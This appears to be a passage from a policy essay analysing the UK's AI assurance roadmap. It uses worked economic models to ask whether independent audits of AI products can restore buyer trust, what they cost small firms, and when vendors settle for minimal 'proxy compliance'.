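To raise quality, DSIT also considered certifying auditors' methods and accrediting their firms, but decided that the market was not ready for either. It warned that certifying methods now could suggest a consensus that does not exist. This caution is sensible, but the roadmap also does not cover the certification of AI products. Buyers may eventually be able to check that an auditor is qualified, but they will still have to find out whether the product is good.

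Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, want the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, to do more for the assurance industry. It could maintain its free testing software, Inspect, as a shared standard, and help set the requirements for auditors of critical infrastructure. But the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, and a private auditor has even less leverage. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and the institute lost access for 17 days.

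### How an audit could bring buyers back

The economic argument that audits can increase the use of AI is sound. It starts from the problem that bad products can drive out good ones when buyers cannot judge quality, which the economist George Akerlof described in 1970 using the example of used cars. Frontier Economics lists this kind of information gap as one of the market's four main barriers.

Suppose half the AI systems on sale are good and the other half are worthless. Each good system is worth £100 to a buyer and costs £70 to make, while a worthless one costs almost nothing. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay at most £50, the average value. The makers of good systems cannot cover their costs, so they leave the market. Buyers then realise that only worthless systems remain, and stop buying.

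Now suppose the law requires every seller to pay £10 for an audit and bans the sale of systems that fail. All the good systems pass, but so does a share *f* of the worthless ones. The most that buyers will pay for a system that has passed is its average value:

price = 100 / (1 + *f*)

The maker of a good system now needs £80 to cover the £70 and the audit. The price reaches £80 only if *f* is 0.25 or less, so the audit must catch at least three quarters of the worthless systems. If it lets half of them through, buyers will pay only £66.67 and sellers of good systems will stay away. If it lets through fewer than one in ten, sellers of worthless systems will give up, because they cannot expect to earn back the fee.

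Auditors can also wrongly fail good systems. If they fail one good system in ten after its maker has already spent the £70, the good sellers will leave once auditors pass more than about one worthless system in nine.

The example also shows why the size of the industry is a poor measure of its value. With 1,000 systems of each kind and a quarter of the worthless ones passing, the sale of the good systems creates £30,000 of value. The 2,000 audits cost £20,000, so the net gain is £10,000, but measuring the industry by the auditors' income would put its worth at £20,000. If buyers could already recognise good systems, the same audits would earn the same income but add no value.

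Buyers must also know roughly how strict the audit is. If they believe it catches every worthless system when it misses half, they will pay £100 for systems worth £66.67 on average. Sales of AI will rise, which will look like success until buyers discover their mistake.

Nobody knows how many bad systems Britain's auditors would pass. DSIT admits that the quality of assurance services is unclear. It cites a World Privacy Forum report which found that 38% of the AI governance tools reviewed mentioned, recommended or used metrics that could cause harm. This is a reason to doubt that the audits are strict enough, though it doesn't measure how many bad systems they would pass.

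The argument also covers only a system's value to its buyer. A hiring tool can save an employer money while treating applicants unfairly, and the employer may have little reason to pay for an audit that protects the applicants. Moreover, the argument depends on buyers agreeing on what "good" means. That is a reasonable assumption for whether a system reads invoices correctly, but less so for whether it is fair. One member of the public told DSIT's researchers, "With bias, it comes down to the morals that someone has." Buyers with different views of fairness will value the same audit result differently.

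### Whether audits make people trust AI

DSIT's evidence about the public comes from focus groups with 35 people. To judge whether a technology was trustworthy, participants looked for shortcuts such as a familiar brand, a friend's recommendation or a certification mark. They wanted details of the assurance only for high-risk uses. They would not trust assurance that came only from a developer with a profit to make, and one participant said, "We need a body we can trust, not the makers of this stuff."

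This suggests that an independent label could influence people, although the groups discussed what they would look for, not what they had bought or used. It also suggests a danger, because people who rely on a label without wanting to know what is behind it are unlikely to notice a lenient audit.

DSIT also surveyed 1,347 business leaders. Only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing British regulations. Most were familiar with compliance audits (94%) and bias audits (62%). These answers suggest that companies may want help, but not that an audit would lead them to adopt more AI. Frontier Economics' analysis suggested that most customers for assurance wanted to protect their reputation.

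Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that uncertainty about risk is a major barrier to companies' use of AI, and that audits can reduce it. They express the value of an AI investment to a cautious company as:

risk-adjusted value = *E* − *λσ*

Here *E* is the expected return, *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return could vary, and *λ* is how much the company dislikes that variation. If *E* is £100,000, *σ* is £60,000 and *λ* is 0.5, the investment is worth £70,000 to the company. An audit that halved *σ* would raise this to £85,000, so the company should be willing to pay up to £15,000 for it. A company that did not mind risk would pay nothing. The formula shows clearly how an audit could help, but somebody would have to measure how much real audits reduce uncertainty and how many companies are holding back because of it.

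techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports signs of demand from other groups, with investors asking for evidence of assurance and insurers considering it when they decide what to cover. These claims are plausible, though techUK's members include companies that sell assurance. In defence and security, where mistakes can do especially serious harm, a study summarised in techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* (2026) still found factors limiting demand as well as supply.

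### The cost to small firms

In the example above, an audit added £10 to the cost of each system sold. In practice, much of an audit's cost is the same however many customers the seller has. Suppose an audit costs £20,000 per product. A company with 2,000 customers pays £10 per customer, but one with 500 pays £40. The smaller company would then need to charge £110 for a system worth £100. An audit that caught every worthless product would still force any company with fewer than 667 customers out of the market, however good its system was.

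Staff time is a further burden. The 2,000 hours that AstraZeneca spent would be a serious loss to a company of ten.

Certification would create a similar problem for auditors, since about 60% of British assurance suppliers are small or medium-sized. DSIT's roadmap cites a 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. The survey found that approval took six months to a year on average and that many firms opted out because of the cost.

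DSIT offered small companies a free self-assessment tool, AI Management Essentials, which condenses the main international standards into a basic set of good practices. It is much cheaper than an audit, but the focus groups distrusted this kind of assurance because the company checks itself. Shared testing software such as Inspect could lower the cost of independent checks.

### Buying the signal without the substance

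A company that needs an audit to make a sale may do just enough to pass. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) call this "proxy compliance" and use a mathematical model to work out when it benefits the company.

In the model, an AI vendor chooses how open its system will be to checking and how much to spend on making it safer. The customer buys any system that meets a fixed minimum of openness, such as a set of required documents, and then decides how closely to monitor it. If harm occurs and somebody can prove it, the vendor may have to pay a penalty.

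The vendor never exceeds the minimum of openness, because more would cost money and make it easier to prove harm. Its spending on safety depends on the penalties it expects:

reduction in risk = (*F* / *k*) × (*H* + *Δ*)

*F* is the scale of the penalty and *k* is how steeply the cost of safety work rises. *H* reflects the evidence from the vendor's required openness and the customer's monitoring. *Δ* reflects the extra evidence from independent audits that the vendor cannot restrict. When changing vendors is hard, the customer can do little with bad news, so it monitors less. *H* then falls, and the vendor spends less on safety.

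Burnat and Davidson illustrate this with a system that has a 60% chance of causing harm if the vendor does nothing. They set *F* / *k* to 1.

| Setting | Reduction in risk | Remaining risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to change supplier, no independent audits | 23 points | 37% |
| Easier to change supplier, no independent audits | 33 points | 27% |
| Easier to change supplier, with independent audits | 60 points | 0% |

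The vendor meets the same minimum level of openness in all three settings, so a customer who looked only at the paperwork would see no difference. The numbers are illustrative, and the result in the last row is perfect because Burnat and Davidson assumed strong audits, setting *Δ* to 1 though about 0.42 would have been enough.

The model leaves out several things that might make a vendor more careful. It has one vendor and one period, so the vendor has no rivals and no future sales that depend on its reputation. Everyone knows the risk in advance. The customer can see how much safety work the vendor has done, yet buys anything that reaches the minimum. This differs from Akerlof's problem, in which buyers would reject the bad product if they could recognise it. The assumption is reasonable for an official who must follow a purchasing checklist, but less so for a company spending its own money.

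Burnat and Davidson warn that an audit can become proxy compliance if the auditor lacks independence or access, or if nobody acts on the findings. New York's employers could satisfy the law with an audit of randomly generated scores. In the model, such an audit adds almost nothing to *Δ*, however much the employer paid for it. Making vendors liable for the harm itself works better in this respect, because they cannot avoid liability by limiting what auditors see.

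Britain's roadmap does little to raise *Δ* directly, because it gives auditors no right of access and sets no penalties for what they find. The consortium's list of the information auditors need could become more than advice, since DSIT has said that it will explore ways to put the resulting guidelines into practice. Public bodies could begin by refusing to buy an AI system unless the vendor agrees to let an independent auditor test it after installation and publish the results.
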